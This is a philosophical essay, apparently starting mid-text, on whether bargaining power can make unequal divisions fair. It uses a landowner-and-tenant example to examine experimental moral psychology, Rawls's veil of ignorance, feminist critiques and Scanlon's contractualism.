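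Brian and George are closer to the landowner and the tenant than Frank and Sam are, but the evidence from their type of story is weaker. Participants judged George's refusal much more harshly than Brian's (30 against 44), but across the five stories of this type it made little difference who asked. In one of these stories, the heating fails in a building before a snowstorm. Jason can stay with his partner across town, but Ronald has to stay in his flat. Participants rated Ronald's request for help slightly higher than Jason's, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Le Pargneux and Cushman suspect that readers thought Ronald needed urgent help. If so, a poor alternative can count in a person's favour once people see it as a need, and the tenant's 0 means both a weak bargaining position and nothing to eat.

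No character in the stories got his advantage through a past wrong, and both parties always gain overall. Le Pargneux and Cushman assume that people would condemn a mafia boss who used his power for extortion, but did not test this. They also note that the stories described single encounters, that participants had nothing real at stake, and that every character had a common American male name. Their experiments are therefore relevant to the gap between 40 and 0, but hardly at all to the theft that produced it.

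### Bargains and donations

In other studies, people often favour equal shares or want more to go to whoever has less. Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025), in *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, suggest that these judgements depend on the setting. They asked outsiders for the morally best split of a fixed amount of money between two people, one of whom was in a stronger position. In one study the two were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, and in another they could trade with a third party. In both, the judgements overwhelmingly favoured the advantaged person, and classic bargaining models predicted them precisely. When the money came as a donation, the judgements favoured the disadvantaged person instead.

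The preprint *Hard bargains and even splits* extends this work to 6,304 participants in nine countries, which makes it less likely that the pattern is peculiar to Americans. When a split required agreement, moral judgements again overwhelmingly followed bargaining power. When a donor alone decided the split, existing inequalities gave neither recipient more bargaining power, and participants favoured equality or the person with less.

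Much then depends on whether people see a situation as a bargain. They will probably accept a larger share for the owner if they see the harvest as something two individuals negotiate over, but they may well favour the tenant if they see it as something a community has to distribute. Owners therefore have an obvious interest in having it seen as a negotiation. Rawls could accept this whole pattern, because his complaint about threat advantage concerned principles for society's basic institutions. Someone can share that complaint and still accept that a person with a good outside offer will get a higher wage.

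People may also prefer a 70 to 30 split without thinking about power. They might simply assume that the owner is entitled to his 40 and then share the remaining 60 equally. Nash's rule gives the same figures, so we cannot infer which reasoning people used from their agreement with a bargaining model. The difference matters to the tenant, because evidence that the land was stolen would undermine the assumption that the owner is entitled to the 40, but would not change who can hold out longer.

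### Objections to the theory

In *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, a 2026 commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Malter and Metcalfe tested resource-rational contractualism by asking people about the morality of two "rational" outcomes. Over 80% of participants considered one outcome immoral, and a plurality considered the other immoral. They conclude that people may well behave as Nash predicted without the result being moral.

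This finding is awkward for anyone who equates a fair division with what rational bargainers would accept. It is less clear how far it counts against Levine and colleagues. Malter and Metcalfe refer both to Nash's bargaining solution and to Nash equilibria, in which nobody can gain by changing only his own behaviour. The lease at 5 can be an equilibrium without being Nash's solution, so people could condemn it and still accept a 70 to 30 split. The finding is also compatible with those of Le Pargneux and Cushman, whose participants often rated the stronger party's refusal below neutral but rated the weaker party's lower still.

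In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar object that Levine and colleagues conflate contractarianism and contractualism. They argue that standards of fairness already influence how people reason during a bargain, so strategic self-interest alone cannot explain moral judgements about unequal parties. Gauthier's proviso raised a similar difficulty for his attempt to derive morality from a bargain.

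Mullen and Bauman (2026) argue in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* that a complete theory of moral thinking must cover what people would agree to given their alternatives, and also whether they consider existing distributions of resources and power just. The second issue matters most for the tenant. They add that people often accept an outcome they would otherwise reject if they think the process was fair. They also doubt that people can imagine negotiations accurately. Negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how much others will agree with them, and some of this misunderstanding remains after an actual negotiation. An owner who works out the fair rent in his head will therefore probably get a higher figure than the tenant would.

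Some moral judgements do not look like the product of bargaining. Lloyd's *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* points to judgements about animals and people not yet born, who cannot bargain with us. Stanford and Poulin's *The difference between street parking and slavery* argues that people experience moral obligations as imposed from outside, and do not feel free to change them as they could change a deal.

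Levine and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They did not claim that their theory covers all moral thinking, and they noted that many people believe that even those with little or no bargaining power have basic rights. In their reply, they say that the commentaries clarified the theory's limitations, and they revise it in response. A narrower theory is easier to defend, but it leaves out the judgements most likely to protect a tenant who is too ill to work.

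### How an unequal division becomes a custom

If people judge by standards they reuse, it matters where those standards come from. Le Pargneux and Cushman connect their findings with simulations by Bruner and O'Connor, whose *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration* (2016) discusses academic co-authors such as a graduate student and her supervisor. One of them must do the tedious work of submitting their article, and the student needs the publication more. According to Le Pargneux and Cushman, such simulations show that unfair arrangements can arise and persist under minimal conditions, even if nobody intends to discriminate.

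An example based on the landowner case, though much simpler than a research simulation, shows how this can happen. Many owners and many tenants meet in random pairs each year. Each owner demands 50 or 70, and each tenant demands 50 or 30. As in the earlier demand game, if their demands add up to more than 100, the owner gets 40 and the tenant gets 0. Over time, people copy whichever demand has done better on average in their own group.

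Suppose that half of each group starts by demanding 50, while the other owners demand 70 and the other tenants demand 30. An owner who demands 70 gets it half the time and gets 40 otherwise. He averages 55, which is more than the 50 he would always get by demanding 50. A tenant who demands 30 always gets it, while one who demands 50 averages only 25. Both groups drift until every owner demands 70 and every tenant demands 30.

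If the owners also got 0 without a deal, the same starting population would end up with equal shares. An owner who demanded 70 would get only 35 on average, so owners would switch to demanding 50. Once more than three fifths of owners demanded 50, tenants would do better by demanding 50 too.

Power makes the unequal custom easier to reach but not inevitable, because the outcome also depends on the starting mix of demands. Even with 40 and 0 as the disagreement point, equal shares become the custom if more than two thirds of the tenants and more than three fifths of the owners demand 50 at the start.

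The custom can also outlast the inequality that produced it. Suppose a court reverses the seizure after everyone has settled on 70 and 30, so that owner and tenant could each grow 20 alone. A tenant who now demands 50 still faces an owner who demands 70, so she ends up with 20 instead of 30. No owner gains by asking for less. The custom would change only if the tenants changed their demands together or someone changed the owners' expectations. If people also think badly of a tenant who refuses the usual terms, as the experiments suggest they might, the first tenant to refuse will lose their good opinion as well as the 10.

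### What judgements about fairness are evidence for

Le Pargneux distinguishes normative theories, which concern what we ought to do, from descriptive ones, which concern how moral thinking works. These experiments are descriptive. Even if nearly everyone thinks it fair for the stronger party to get more in a negotiation, they could be mistaken.

Contract theorists cannot simply ignore such judgements, though, because they often use intuitions about cases to test their principles. A contractarian can say that people already accept what the theory implies, and that rules matching their expectations are more likely to last. An egalitarian can reply that the way people acquired these judgements makes them poor evidence. If people get their ideas of fairness from the bargains around them, those in a society where owners always get 70 will come to think 70 fair, whether or not it is.

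This reply has some force, but it could also undermine the egalitarian's case. Le Pargneux and Cushman cite researchers who trace the dislike of inequality itself to the logic of bargaining. If this origin discredits a judgement, it may also discredit the intuition in favour of equal shares. The contractarian is in a slightly better position, since he thinks morality consists of mutually beneficial agreements and can accept that moral judgements come from them. But the bargains people learned from may have begun with one party taking something by force, and his own theory would then give him a reason to distrust the resulting judgements.

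The experiments are better evidence about how unequal power works. They suggest that people in a weak position can lose sympathy as well as income, and that outsiders with nothing to gain may help to keep the weaker party compliant. Anyone trying to improve the tenant's terms would need to know this. They would also need to know whether people would still accept the owner's 70 after learning how he got the field, which these experiments did not test.

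## Does choosing behind a veil of ignorance remove the effect of power?

A man who knows he is rich may find it rational to propose that welfare taxes count as unjust, but he will most likely propose the opposite if he knows he is poor. Rawls (1999) uses this example in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice* to explain why he imagines people choosing principles without such knowledge. He claims, in a passage quoted by the blogger Glenn Peoples, that the outcome then does not depend on "the relative balance of social forces".

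### What the parties know

The parties in the original position choose principles for a single society, and Rawls assumes that all its members can cooperate fully. In later writings he describes the parties as trustees, each trying to do as well as possible for the person she represents. They choose once and cannot revise their choice.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, a party does not know the class, wealth, race, sex, strength or intelligence of the person she represents, or that person's religion, values or attitude to risk. She also knows nothing about the history, population or wealth of the society. She does know general facts about economics, psychology and biology, and that people need what Rawls calls primary goods, whatever else they want. These are rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, the powers that go with offices,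 and the social conditions of self-respect.

Rawls contrasts choosing behind a veil of ignorance with Locke's contract, in which people know everything about themselves. Under Locke's contract, women, and men without enough property, could rationally give up their equal political rights in exchange for the benefits of living under a government. A small class of propertied men would then hold power with everyone's consent. Rawls takes this outcome to show that the starting conditions were unfair.

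### Why nobody can hold out for more

A party who doesn't know whether she represents the owner or the tenant cannot use the owner's 40 to press for a larger share. Rawls also gives her no fallback if the parties fail to agree. He thinks people develop their abilities, even reason and language, only as members of a society, so it makes no sense to ask how much more income a person has than he would have had outside one. Even the owner's 40 depends on a law of property, and the parties have not yet chosen the principles for assessing such laws.

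The parties receive a list of conceptions of justice, including several versions of utilitarianism. They compare the conceptions in pairs and unanimously agree on one without bargaining. A principle may not contain names or descriptions designed to pick out particular people, so the parties cannot adopt a rule that the family now holding the field keeps it.

Gauthier and the philosopher Jean Hampton objected that choosing behind a veil of ignorance is hardly a contract, because if all the parties have the same information and interests, one person could make the choice alone. The encyclopedia entry replies that some agreements, like a marriage or the Mayflower Compact, are mutual pledges made without bargaining. Each party must be able to keep the pledge in good faith wherever she ends up, which counts against principles that the worst-off would resent. This gives the agreement a role in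 the choice of principles, but ignorance is still what stops the owner from pressing his advantage.

### The two principles

Rawls argues that the parties would choose two principles. Freeman (2024) gives the final wording of both in *A Response to David Blankfein-Tabachnick & Kevin A. Kordana*. The first gives each person an equal claim to a fully adequate scheme of basic rights and liberties, such as freedom of conscience, free speech and the vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if they go with positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls calls the latter condition the difference principle. The first principle has priority, so tenants may not trade away their votes for a better income.

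Rawls argues for these principles over utilitarianism using the maximin rule, by which a chooser takes the option whose worst outcome is best. He thinks the rule is rational when the chooser has little basis for estimating probabilities, can accept the outcome it guarantees, and could not accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. He does not recommend it for ordinary decisions. A utilitarian society might suppress a minority religion if this raised total satisfaction. A party who may represent a believer cannot risk that, because the choice is final.

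The first principle also guarantees the "fair value" of the political liberties, but not of other liberties. By this Rawls means that people with similar ability and motivation should have roughly the same chance of holding office and influencing elections, whatever their wealth. This is his main safeguard against wealth turning into power. If owners and tenants have one vote each but the owners pay for every campaign, the tenants' votes may do little to protect a law on rents. Because fair value is part of the first principle, a gap in wealth that undermined this guarantee would be unjust even if the gap raised the incomes of the poorest.

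Limits on campaign contributions might help secure the fair value of political liberties, but they can conflict with free speech, and Rawls has no general rule for ranking one basic liberty above another. The guarantee of fair value also covers only political liberties, so a tenant may have as much influence over elections as her landlord and still be afraid to complain to him about the roof.

### Three land schemes

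Suppose a society can organise its farmland in three ways, each of which would leave half of its people better off than the other half. Total output varies because the arrangements give people different incentives to work and invest.

| Scheme | Better-off | Worse-off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large estates let to tenants | 80 | 30 | 55 |
| Shared land with equal incomes | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Small farms, with extra pay for managing the water supply | 60 | 46 | 53 |

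Under the maximin rule, the chooser picks the small farms, because their worst outcome, 46, is the highest of the three. Before Rawls published on the subject, the economist John Harsanyi had proposed a different rule, under which a chooser who does not know which position she will occupy should treat every position as equally likely and maximise expected welfare. If welfare rises evenly with income, she will choose the estates, which have the highest average.

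Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. If the estates paid 1,000 and 45, maximin would still favour the small farms, even though each better-off person would lose 940 so that each worse-off person could gain 1. Rawls can answer that the conditions for using maximin no longer hold, because someone who can live with 46 can presumably live with 45. An income of 30 is different if it means hunger, but if it is a decent income and everyone's liberties are safe, the case for maximin is weak here too. The encyclopedia entry notes that Rawls uses maximin mainly to defend the basic liberties and fair opportunity. For the difference principle he relies more on reciprocity, the idea that those who do better should not gain at the expense of those who do worse.

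Harsanyi's rule does not always favour the estates either. The estates have the highest average income only if more than four ninths of the people are in the better-off position, and societies of large estates usually have far more tenants than owners. With nine tenants to each owner, the average is 35 on the estates and 47.4 on the small farms. Even with equal numbers of people in the two positions, the small farms come out slightly ahead if satisfaction rises with the square root of income.

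Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, thinks the two sides are modelling different moral ideals and that neither has simply made a mistake in decision theory. Rawls's model expresses autonomy and reciprocity between persons, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern for everyone's welfare added together. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* describes a standoff in which the argument for maximin is not compelling, but total welfare is only one of many things morality might require us to maximise. If so, ignorance alone does not determine how much the weaker party gets. Under Harsanyi's rule nobody uses a bargaining advantage, but the worse-off may still end up with 30, as the tenant did under Nash's rule.

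Rawls has another reason to hide more from the chooser than Harsanyi does. Harsanyi's chooser does not know who she is, but she knows what everybody wants. Tenants who grew up on large estates may have learned to want little, and she would then count their contentment in favour of the estates. The encyclopedia entry makes the same point about racial prejudice that people acquire in a segregated society. Power can influence an impartial choice by shaping what people want, so Rawls hides those desires as well as people's identities.

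The equal scheme fares better under the difference principle than the table suggests. Freeman argues that the principle allows a society to stop short of maximizing the worst-off position for a legitimate reason, such as preserving a sense of community. On his reading, people could justly choose 45 each over 60 and 46. The estates remain unjust, because the worse-off could have 46 instead of 30 if the income of the better-off fell from 80 to 60.

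### What the figures leave out

Two villages could both have incomes of 60 and 46, even if the worse-off families have secure plots in one and the better-off can evict them at will in the other. The figures would also be the same whether the worse-off in either village were the grandchildren of people whose land was stolen or of the thieves.

Rawls can partly address eviction. His primary goods include the powers of office and the social conditions of self-respect, and he wants citizens to be independent enough that nobody has to be subservient to another. A party who counted insecurity as a loss might value the 46 in the second village at less than 45, and would then prefer equal incomes. But Rawls doesn't say how much income makes up for living under someone else's power. Freeman's account of property also protects the tenant unevenly. Personal property, which can include a home, comes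 under the first principle because people need it for their independence. Although the tenant depends on the field for food, it is a productive asset and so comes under the difference principle.

The theft is harder to account for behind the veil. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected that the original position cannot produce historical principles, which make a person's claim to something depend on how they got it. He wanted to protect legitimate owners from redistribution, but the tenant can make the same objection. She claims the field because of what happened to her grandparents, and her claim would stand even if she were well off. Rawls replied that the difference principle does not impose a fixed pattern, since fair shares depend on what people actually do under a fair social process. This makes history count once fair rules are in force, but it doesn't help someone whose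 family lost its land before then.

### What may the parties know about race, sex and class?

Behind the veil, a party is not allowed to know her own race, sex or class, or the history of her society. She is allowed to know the general findings of social science, but these are hard to separate from historical facts. "The owner's grandfather took this field" is clearly a historical fact. "Where one group takes another's land, the advantage tends to last for generations" seems more like a general finding, although people learn it from history.

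Parties who know only that people differ in race and sex might be satisfied with equal rights and open competition for jobs. If they also know how people have used these differences to dominate others, they have reason to demand more. Abbey's (2013) survey of three decades of feminist responses, in *Feminist Interpretations of John Rawls*, includes two such arguments. Karen Green argued in 1986 that women who bear and raise children are less free than the fathers, and that parties aware of this would limit men's freedom to walk away. Linda Hirshman argued in 1994 that parties who might turn out to be women would apply principles of justice even to intimate relationships, because many threats to women, such as rape, do not come from the state. She argued that they would also insist on collective action to make up for women's physical disadvantages.

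A theorist can use the original position to work out what follows from facts about domination, but must already know those facts. Lara Trout, another critic in Abbey's survey, points out that Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their economic position. A party who follows him could overlook how a prosperous member of a despised minority lives.

Rawls treats the injustice of racial discrimination as a provisional fixed point that any conception of justice must fit. If the principles chosen in the original position conflicted with such convictions, he would revise either the convictions or the description of the original position until they matched, a state he calls reflective equilibrium. The original position therefore cannot independently prove that racial discrimination is wrong. A better test of the original position is whether it can show an inequality to be unjust before many people,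 including the theorist, recognise it as such.

### Okin and the family

Rawls listed the monogamous family among the major institutions of society without asking whether it was just. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin addressed this in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989). As Abbey reports, she complained that he had not originally included sex among the things the parties do not know, and that he ignored how deeply gender structures society. But she thought that his theory, consistently applied, would challenge the whole gender system.

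Susan Moller Okin argues from Rawls's own premises. He counts the family as part of the basic structure, so the principles of justice should apply to it. The parties behind the veil know how families generally work, including that women do most of the work of raising children and so often depend on a husband's income. Since any party may turn out to be the wife, they would all reject any arrangement that puts people at a disadvantage because of their sex.

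Okin's marriage example is the best evidence that the original position can be used to condemn real power. The husband may not have used force, and both spouses may be better off than they would be alone. If the wife has poor prospects outside the marriage, a bargaining theorist could approve very unequal terms. The parties in Okin's original position still condemn those terms, along with the social arrangements that make her prospects so poor.

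Rawls accepted part of the criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* quotes him as calling women's disproportionate share of childcare "a long and historic injustice". He proposed that the law should entitle a wife who raises children to an equal share of what her husband earns during the marriage, and to half the increase in the family's assets if they divorce. But he left couples free to decide who looks after the children, and he did not apply the two principles directly inside the family. It is unclear whether a wife could enforce her share during the marriage or sign it away beforehand. If her husband controls the bank account, her right to half his earnings may be worth little until she leaves him.

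Okin became less hopeful after *Political Liberalism* (1993), in which Rawls tried to make his theory acceptable to people with very different religious and moral views. She feared that he would tolerate doctrines that teach women's inferiority, so that children would learn at home the opposite of what they must accept as citizens. Her earlier argument still holds if one keeps the original position and drops some of the later tolerance. But that argument also required somebody to notice how families work and insist that this mattered, so people using the original position may condemn only the inequalities they already know to look for.

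### Why Rawls starts with a just society

The parties assume strict compliance, meaning that everyone will keep to the principles they choose. Rawls calls the study of principles under this assumption ideal theory, while nonideal theory deals with societies in which people do not comply. One reason for assuming compliance is that each party needs to know the others will not break the agreement once they learn who they are. Another is that Rawls thinks a moral principle must be one that everybody can follow, so he rules out any principle that would be reasonable to follow only while others followed a different one.

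Rawls also thought that nonideal theory depends on ideal theory. In his view, we measure how unjust a society is by how far it departs from just principles without sufficient reason, and reformers need those principles to know what to aim for. This measure works fairly well for the tenant, since a lease at 5, with eviction at the owner's pleasure, is far from anything the parties would accept. The economist Amartya Sen, among others, considers the ideal unnecessary, and people can see that 46 is better than hunger without having found the best possible scheme. Rawls's principles are more useful in disputed cases, where owners insist that their advantages benefit everyone and somebody has to say what would count as a benefit.

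Rawls's assumption of strict compliance, that everyone will follow just principles, makes it much harder for his theory to address the theft of land. Parties who know that people often seize land could adopt a rule requiring anyone who does so, or their heirs, to return it or pay compensation. Such a rule names nobody, so it would pass Rawls's test of generality even behind a thick veil. But parties who assume strict compliance have no reason to adopt it. Charles Mills, who later revised the veil to let the parties know about racial injustice, objected to this assumption in particular.

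### What Rawls offers an unjust society

Rawls has a more general principle for societies too poor or troubled to give liberty its usual priority. It requires all primary goods, including liberties, to be distributed equally unless an unequal distribution benefits the least favoured. This gives some guidance, but it weakens the protection of liberty where the powerful may already be able to do much as they like. For example, owners could argue that tenants are better fed without the vote, and anyone applying the principle would have to consider that argument.

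More often, Freeman explains, reformers must look for the least unjust scheme available while gradually moving the economy towards a just one. He illustrates the difficulty with compensation for injuries. A manager in the top 0.1% of American earners makes about $3.3 million a year. If an accident leaves him unable to work for 20 years, the usual rule of restoring what he lost could give him over $66 million. Freeman guesses that the best-paid managers in a just economy might earn between $500,000 and $1 million a year, so his loss would be far smaller.

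The tenant faces the same problem in the opposite direction. If an accident stops her working for 20 years, compensation based on the 5 a year she gets under her lease comes to 100. Based on the 46 a year she would have under the small-farm scheme, it comes to 920. Freeman thinks courts cannot just use the ideal figure, because most judges and jurors would reject it, so he recommends whatever workable rule most improves the position of the least advantaged relative to those above them. That seems sensible, but what is workable depends partly on what the owners can block. Their power can therefore still determine how far the principles are put into practice, even though the veil keeps it from influencing which principles are chosen.

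Rawls assigned compensation for past injustice to nonideal theory and worked out little of it. His difference principle would help the tenant because she is badly off. A newcomer who was just as poor would have an equal claim to the new farms, and if the tenant had made money elsewhere, the principle would give her no claim to her grandparents' field.

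## Can the weaker party reject principles that favour the stronger?

Nobody behind Rawls's veil of ignorance can complain about the theft of the field, because nobody there knows that it happened. Scanlon lets the tenant bring it up, along with everything else she knows about her life. The owner may do the same, so her chances of rejecting a principle that favours the owner depend on which complaints count and how much weight they get.

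### How the test works

Under Scanlon's test, principles must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject "as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement", in the full wording quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Jussi Suikkanen's *Contractualism*, a short book on Scanlon's theory and its rivals, analyses the test step by step. The owner's power to evict is a convenient example.

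One candidate principle would let an owner evict a tenant at any time. Another would let him do so only if she stops paying rent or ruins the soil. Each includes some idea of its exceptions and of how much it matters when it conflicts with other principles, so neither is a rigid rule.

Then we imagine everybody adopting one principle or the other, and ask what lives people would lead as a result. Scanlon calls these lives standpoints. Whatever makes a life less worth choosing is a burden, and gives the person living it a reason to object. Since a principle applies repeatedly, small burdens can add up. If landlords may call on their tenants for an hour of unpaid help whenever they like, a tenant whose landlord does so every day loses 365 hours a year.

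Some objections don't count. The tenant cannot object that eviction would wrong her, because the test is supposed to establish whether it would. Nor can she add her neighbours' burdens to her own, since an objection must concern the objector's own life. Her reasons must also be generic, meaning they don't depend on one person's particular tastes or aims. Everyone has reason to avoid bodily harm, for example, and to want to be able to rely on others' promises. Well-being counts too, but Scanlon does not reduce all other reasons to it.

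We compare the strongest objection that any individual has to each principle. If owners may evict only for cause, the worst-placed owner has to keep a tenant he dislikes or could replace with a better farmer. If they may evict at will, the worst-placed tenant loses her home and her food without warning. Her objection is clearly stronger, so she can reasonably reject eviction at will, and he cannot reasonably reject the rule requiring cause.

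Scanlon doesn't need a veil of ignorance here, because he assumes that the owner also wants principles that others could not reasonably reject. An owner with that aim doesn't consider how long the tenant can hold out. The 40 he could live on without her gives him no leverage, and if anything it weakens his objection, because he has less to fear from either rule.

Comparing people one by one in this way tends to favour whoever is worst off. The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford, whom Scanlon quotes, concludes that this comparison leads to an exceedingly demanding principle of aid, which she thinks is an appropriate response to the world as it is.

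However, *Generic Moral Grounding* (2020) raises the objection that generic reasons apply in only some of the cases a principle covers, so the principle seems too broad. The case against eviction at will rests on tenants' need for a secure home and livelihood, but a rule against it would also protect a rich man who rents a paddock for his racehorses. A contractualist could add an exception for him, but landlords would then argue that their own tenants fall under it.

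### Control as a ground for objecting

The kind owner in the earlier example gives his tenant 50 a year and has never evicted anyone, although he could. The tenant is neither hungry nor homeless, so it is less obvious what burden she can cite.

Scanlon's later book *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018) gives six reasons for objecting to inequality, according to the Harvard Kennedy School's summary. One is that it can give the rich unacceptable forms of control over the lives of people who have less. Jonathan Wolff's review notes that Scanlon, drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, accepts two main reasons for valuing liberty: being able to do what one wants and not being subject to another person's will. The second helps explain why control should matter in itself. The kind owner's tenant can mostly do what she wants, but she is still subject to his will, which everyone has a generic reason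 to avoid.

Scanlon makes a similar point about politics. According to a review of *Why Does Inequality Matter?* in Philosophy Now, he thinks rich people who monopolised political power would violate one of his conditions of political fairness even if they always used it benevolently. He also discusses employment. According to another review of the book, he accepts that firms need to hire and fire as conditions change, but sees no good reason why workers alone should bear the burden. He wants safeguards so that people who lose their jobs do not also lose control over their lives.

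On this view, we can learn little about what is wrong with a gap from its size. Scanlon (2019) compares two societies in which 99% of people have the same tolerable income. The remaining 1% are much richer in one society and much poorer in the other. The two may have the same Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, but the people in them have different things to object to. It also matters whether the rich are landlords and employers or just a few athletes with no special power over anyone.

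A principle can also burden someone through the grounds on which it treats people differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lawn that survives as long as nine people in ten keep off it. If the rule lets a privileged racial minority walk on the grass, the others can reject it, even if they would rather nobody walked there. Their only burden is that the rule treats race as a reason to favour someone. Likewise, a custom that reserves land ownership for certain families would give the tenant an objection besides her low income.

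The tenant's objection to the kind owner's control need not be very strong to succeed, because the owner has so little to set against it. If he never evicts anyone without cause, a rule against doing so takes away only a power he does not use. A harsher owner would lose more, but his tenants have more to fear from him. Scanlon's test therefore handles the power to evict better than Rawls's income figures did. It is a separate question whether subjection to another's will could be the foundation of an ethics rather than one objection among several.

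### Where to measure a loss from

Dividing the harvest is a harder case than eviction. Suppose the present lease gives the owner 70 and the tenant 30, and the tenant proposes equal shares. The owner would get 20 less than he does now. But if nobody had seized the land, each could have grown 20 alone, and they would have agreed on 50 each. He would lose nothing compared with that division.

| Measured from | Owner's loss under equal shares | Tenant's loss under the present lease |
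|---|---|---|
| The present lease | 20 | 0 |
| The division without the seizure | 0 | 20 |

Under either baseline, only one party has a complaint, so choosing the baseline decides the case before anyone weighs an objection.

Scanlon can reply that his test uses neither. A standpoint is a life under a principle, so we should compare the lives people would lead under the two principles, whatever they have now. The owner would lose 20 under equal shares compared with the lease, and the tenant would lose the same amount under the lease compared with equal shares. But the strength of a person's reason does not depend only on the size of the loss. Scanlon is inclined to agree with Derek Parfit, who argued that a person's reason to want a benefit may be stronger the worse off she would be without it. The tenant has 30 under the lease, while the owner still has 50 under equal shares. The tenant's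 objection is therefore stronger, and she can reject the lease.

This is a good reply, and it doesn't presuppose any theory of who owned what. But it justifies the tenant's 20 on grounds unrelated to the theft, so, like Rawls's difference principle, it would justify the same amount for any equally poor newcomer.

Deciding which principles to hold fixed also has much the same effect as choosing a baseline. Nobody can assess every principle at once, and Adams (2001), in *Scanlon's Contractualism*, quotes Scanlon's remark that in assessing one principle "we must hold many others fixed". If we hold existing property law fixed while we consider rents, the owner can object that equal shares take away part of the return on something that belongs to him. He cannot make that objection if we instead hold fixed a rule that people must give back what their families seized.

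The philosopher Adams, who admired the book, thought the difficulty went further. Someone who rejects a principle as unfair must judge it unfair enough to justify forbidding the conduct it permits, and Adams saw little difference between that and judging the conduct wrong. He accepted that Scanlon's account is a good guide to deciding what is right, but doubted that it explains what wrongness is. Deciding what is right matters more to the tenant, but she faces a similar problem, because people who take the owner's title for granted will disagree with those who don't about what "unfair" means.

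Scanlon's best answer is to test the property law itself. Wolff reports that Scanlon rejects the idea of property rights that exist before any institutions. People have rights to what they own only as part of a system that benefits everyone. If property is so concentrated that some people cannot find a home, the system no longer meets the condition that justified it, and redistribution or a basic income becomes necessary. The owner can't simply reply that the field is his, nor can the tenant simply reply that it belongs to her family, because the point at issue is who the law should treat as its owner.

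A woman whose grandparents' field was seized can object to a principle that lets people keep whatever they seize and pass it on to their heirs. Everyone who farms has strong reason to want assurance that nobody will take their land by force, and this principle would weaken that assurance. Somebody in her grandparents' position could reasonably reject it, so those who seize land, and probably their heirs, have a duty to return it or pay for it. On this argument, the theft matters morally because of reasons that anyone has. But we still need to know that the grandparents held the field under an arrangement that others could not reasonably have rejected.

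But a man who bought the field in good faith also wants security. Scanlon's 2025 paper makes an argument about bodily organs that bears on the buyer's case. Parfit imagined that Grey could give an organ to White, losing a few years of life and giving White many more. Most people think Grey may keep it. Parfit argued that Scanlon must disagree, because White has more at stake. Scanlon answers that if people could demand organs whenever they would benefit more from them, White could not count on those extra years either, because somebody needier might take the organ from him. An unlimited right to reclaim land would have a similar defect, since the tenant's family might recover the field and then lose it to the descendants of whoever had farmed it a century earlier.

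A principle that survives both objections would probably be a compromise. It might let the family claim compensation for two or three generations and leave a good-faith buyer in possession, with most of the cost falling on those who gained from the seizure. The test can get this far without a prior theory of just shares, but it doesn't determine the amount of compensation or the time limit. Someone still has to judge how long the security of people who lost their land should outweigh that of the current holders, and landowners and tenants will probably disagree.

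### Who decides what is reasonable?

For Scanlon, whether a person has sufficient reason to reject a principle is a fact about reasons, not something anyone decides. Powerful people can be wrong about it like anyone else.

Scanlon's use of generic reasons protects people who have come to expect very little, because these reasons depend on a person's situation and not on how she feels about it. Suikkanen explains that Scanlon considered a simpler theory, on which an action is right if the people it affects actually accept the justification for it. He gave it up because some people who think their own interests matter less than other people's will accept bad treatment. On his own theory, a tenant who sincerely thinks 30 is plenty for someone like her has the same grounds for objecting as a tenant who is furious.

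According to *Why Does Inequality Matter?*, Scanlon thinks discrimination is even worse when its victims come to believe in their own inferiority. He also holds, in Wolff's account, that a choice can justify an unequal result only if the person made it under good conditions. If someone never applied for a job because a poor school left her ignorant of it, her failure to apply doesn't justify her lower income. A tenant who grew up on the estate and never learned what farmers elsewhere pay is in much the same position when she signs the lease.

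Even if power cannot alter the facts about reasons, it can distort the judgments that people make about them when they apply the test. The result depends heavily on which reasons they accept as generic. The tenant may want this particular field because her grandparents are buried there, and the owner may want to keep it because three generations of his family have lived on it. An owner drawing up the list of generic reasons might well describe his own wish as an interest in stable possession, which everyone shares, and hers as a private attachment, although either description fits both wishes.

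Custom raises the same problem in another form. Under what Scanlon calls the Principle of Established Practices, it is wrong to depart from a widely accepted practice that meets a real need, unless the practice is unfair or more burdensome than necessary. Everyone gains from having some settled way to divide a harvest, so whether a tenant may refuse the customary 30 depends on whether the custom is unfair. If everyone she knows grew up with it, few of them are likely to think so. Their opinion doesn't determine whether it is unfair, but she will have trouble finding anyone to support her even if she is right.

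Scanlon does not always use the present as the baseline for measuring losses, and one of his examples shows how he would resist a custom that favours the stronger. People of high status may dislike changes that make them less special, but he gives this no weight because nobody is morally entitled to a feeling of superiority. That seems right, but it relies on a judgement about what the privileged are entitled to, and an owner who thinks he deserves his rank will not share that judgement.

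### What Scanlon changed in 2025

Scanlon regrets the name "contractualism" and now thinks his formulation of the theory has "some serious problems", though he doesn't regret having offered it. Several of his revisions bear on the tenant's case.

Scanlon defends the word "reasonable" against the charge that it already assumes moral ideas. It means only what someone has sufficient reason to do, given a specified range of considerations. The moral content comes from the specification, which includes everyone's personal reasons and gives similar reasons the same importance, whoever has them. Scanlon admits that these conditions are moral but denies that they make the theory circular. He thinks people should accept morality because it is an appealing way to live with others, not because others are entitled to such treatment.

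The largest change concerns numbers. Scanlon used to compare each objection with only the strongest objection on the other side. He now regards this as a mistake, because it fails to take everyone's reasons into account. Suppose the tide is rising around three people on one rock and four on another, and a boat can reach only one of the rocks. A principle that let the rescuer save the three would give each of the four a reason to object. None of the four can add the others' reasons to his own. But each can point out that rejecting the principle would also save the other three people on his rock, whose reasons counterbalance those of the three on the other rock. His own reason is then unopposed and is sufficient to reject the principle, so the rescuer must save the four.

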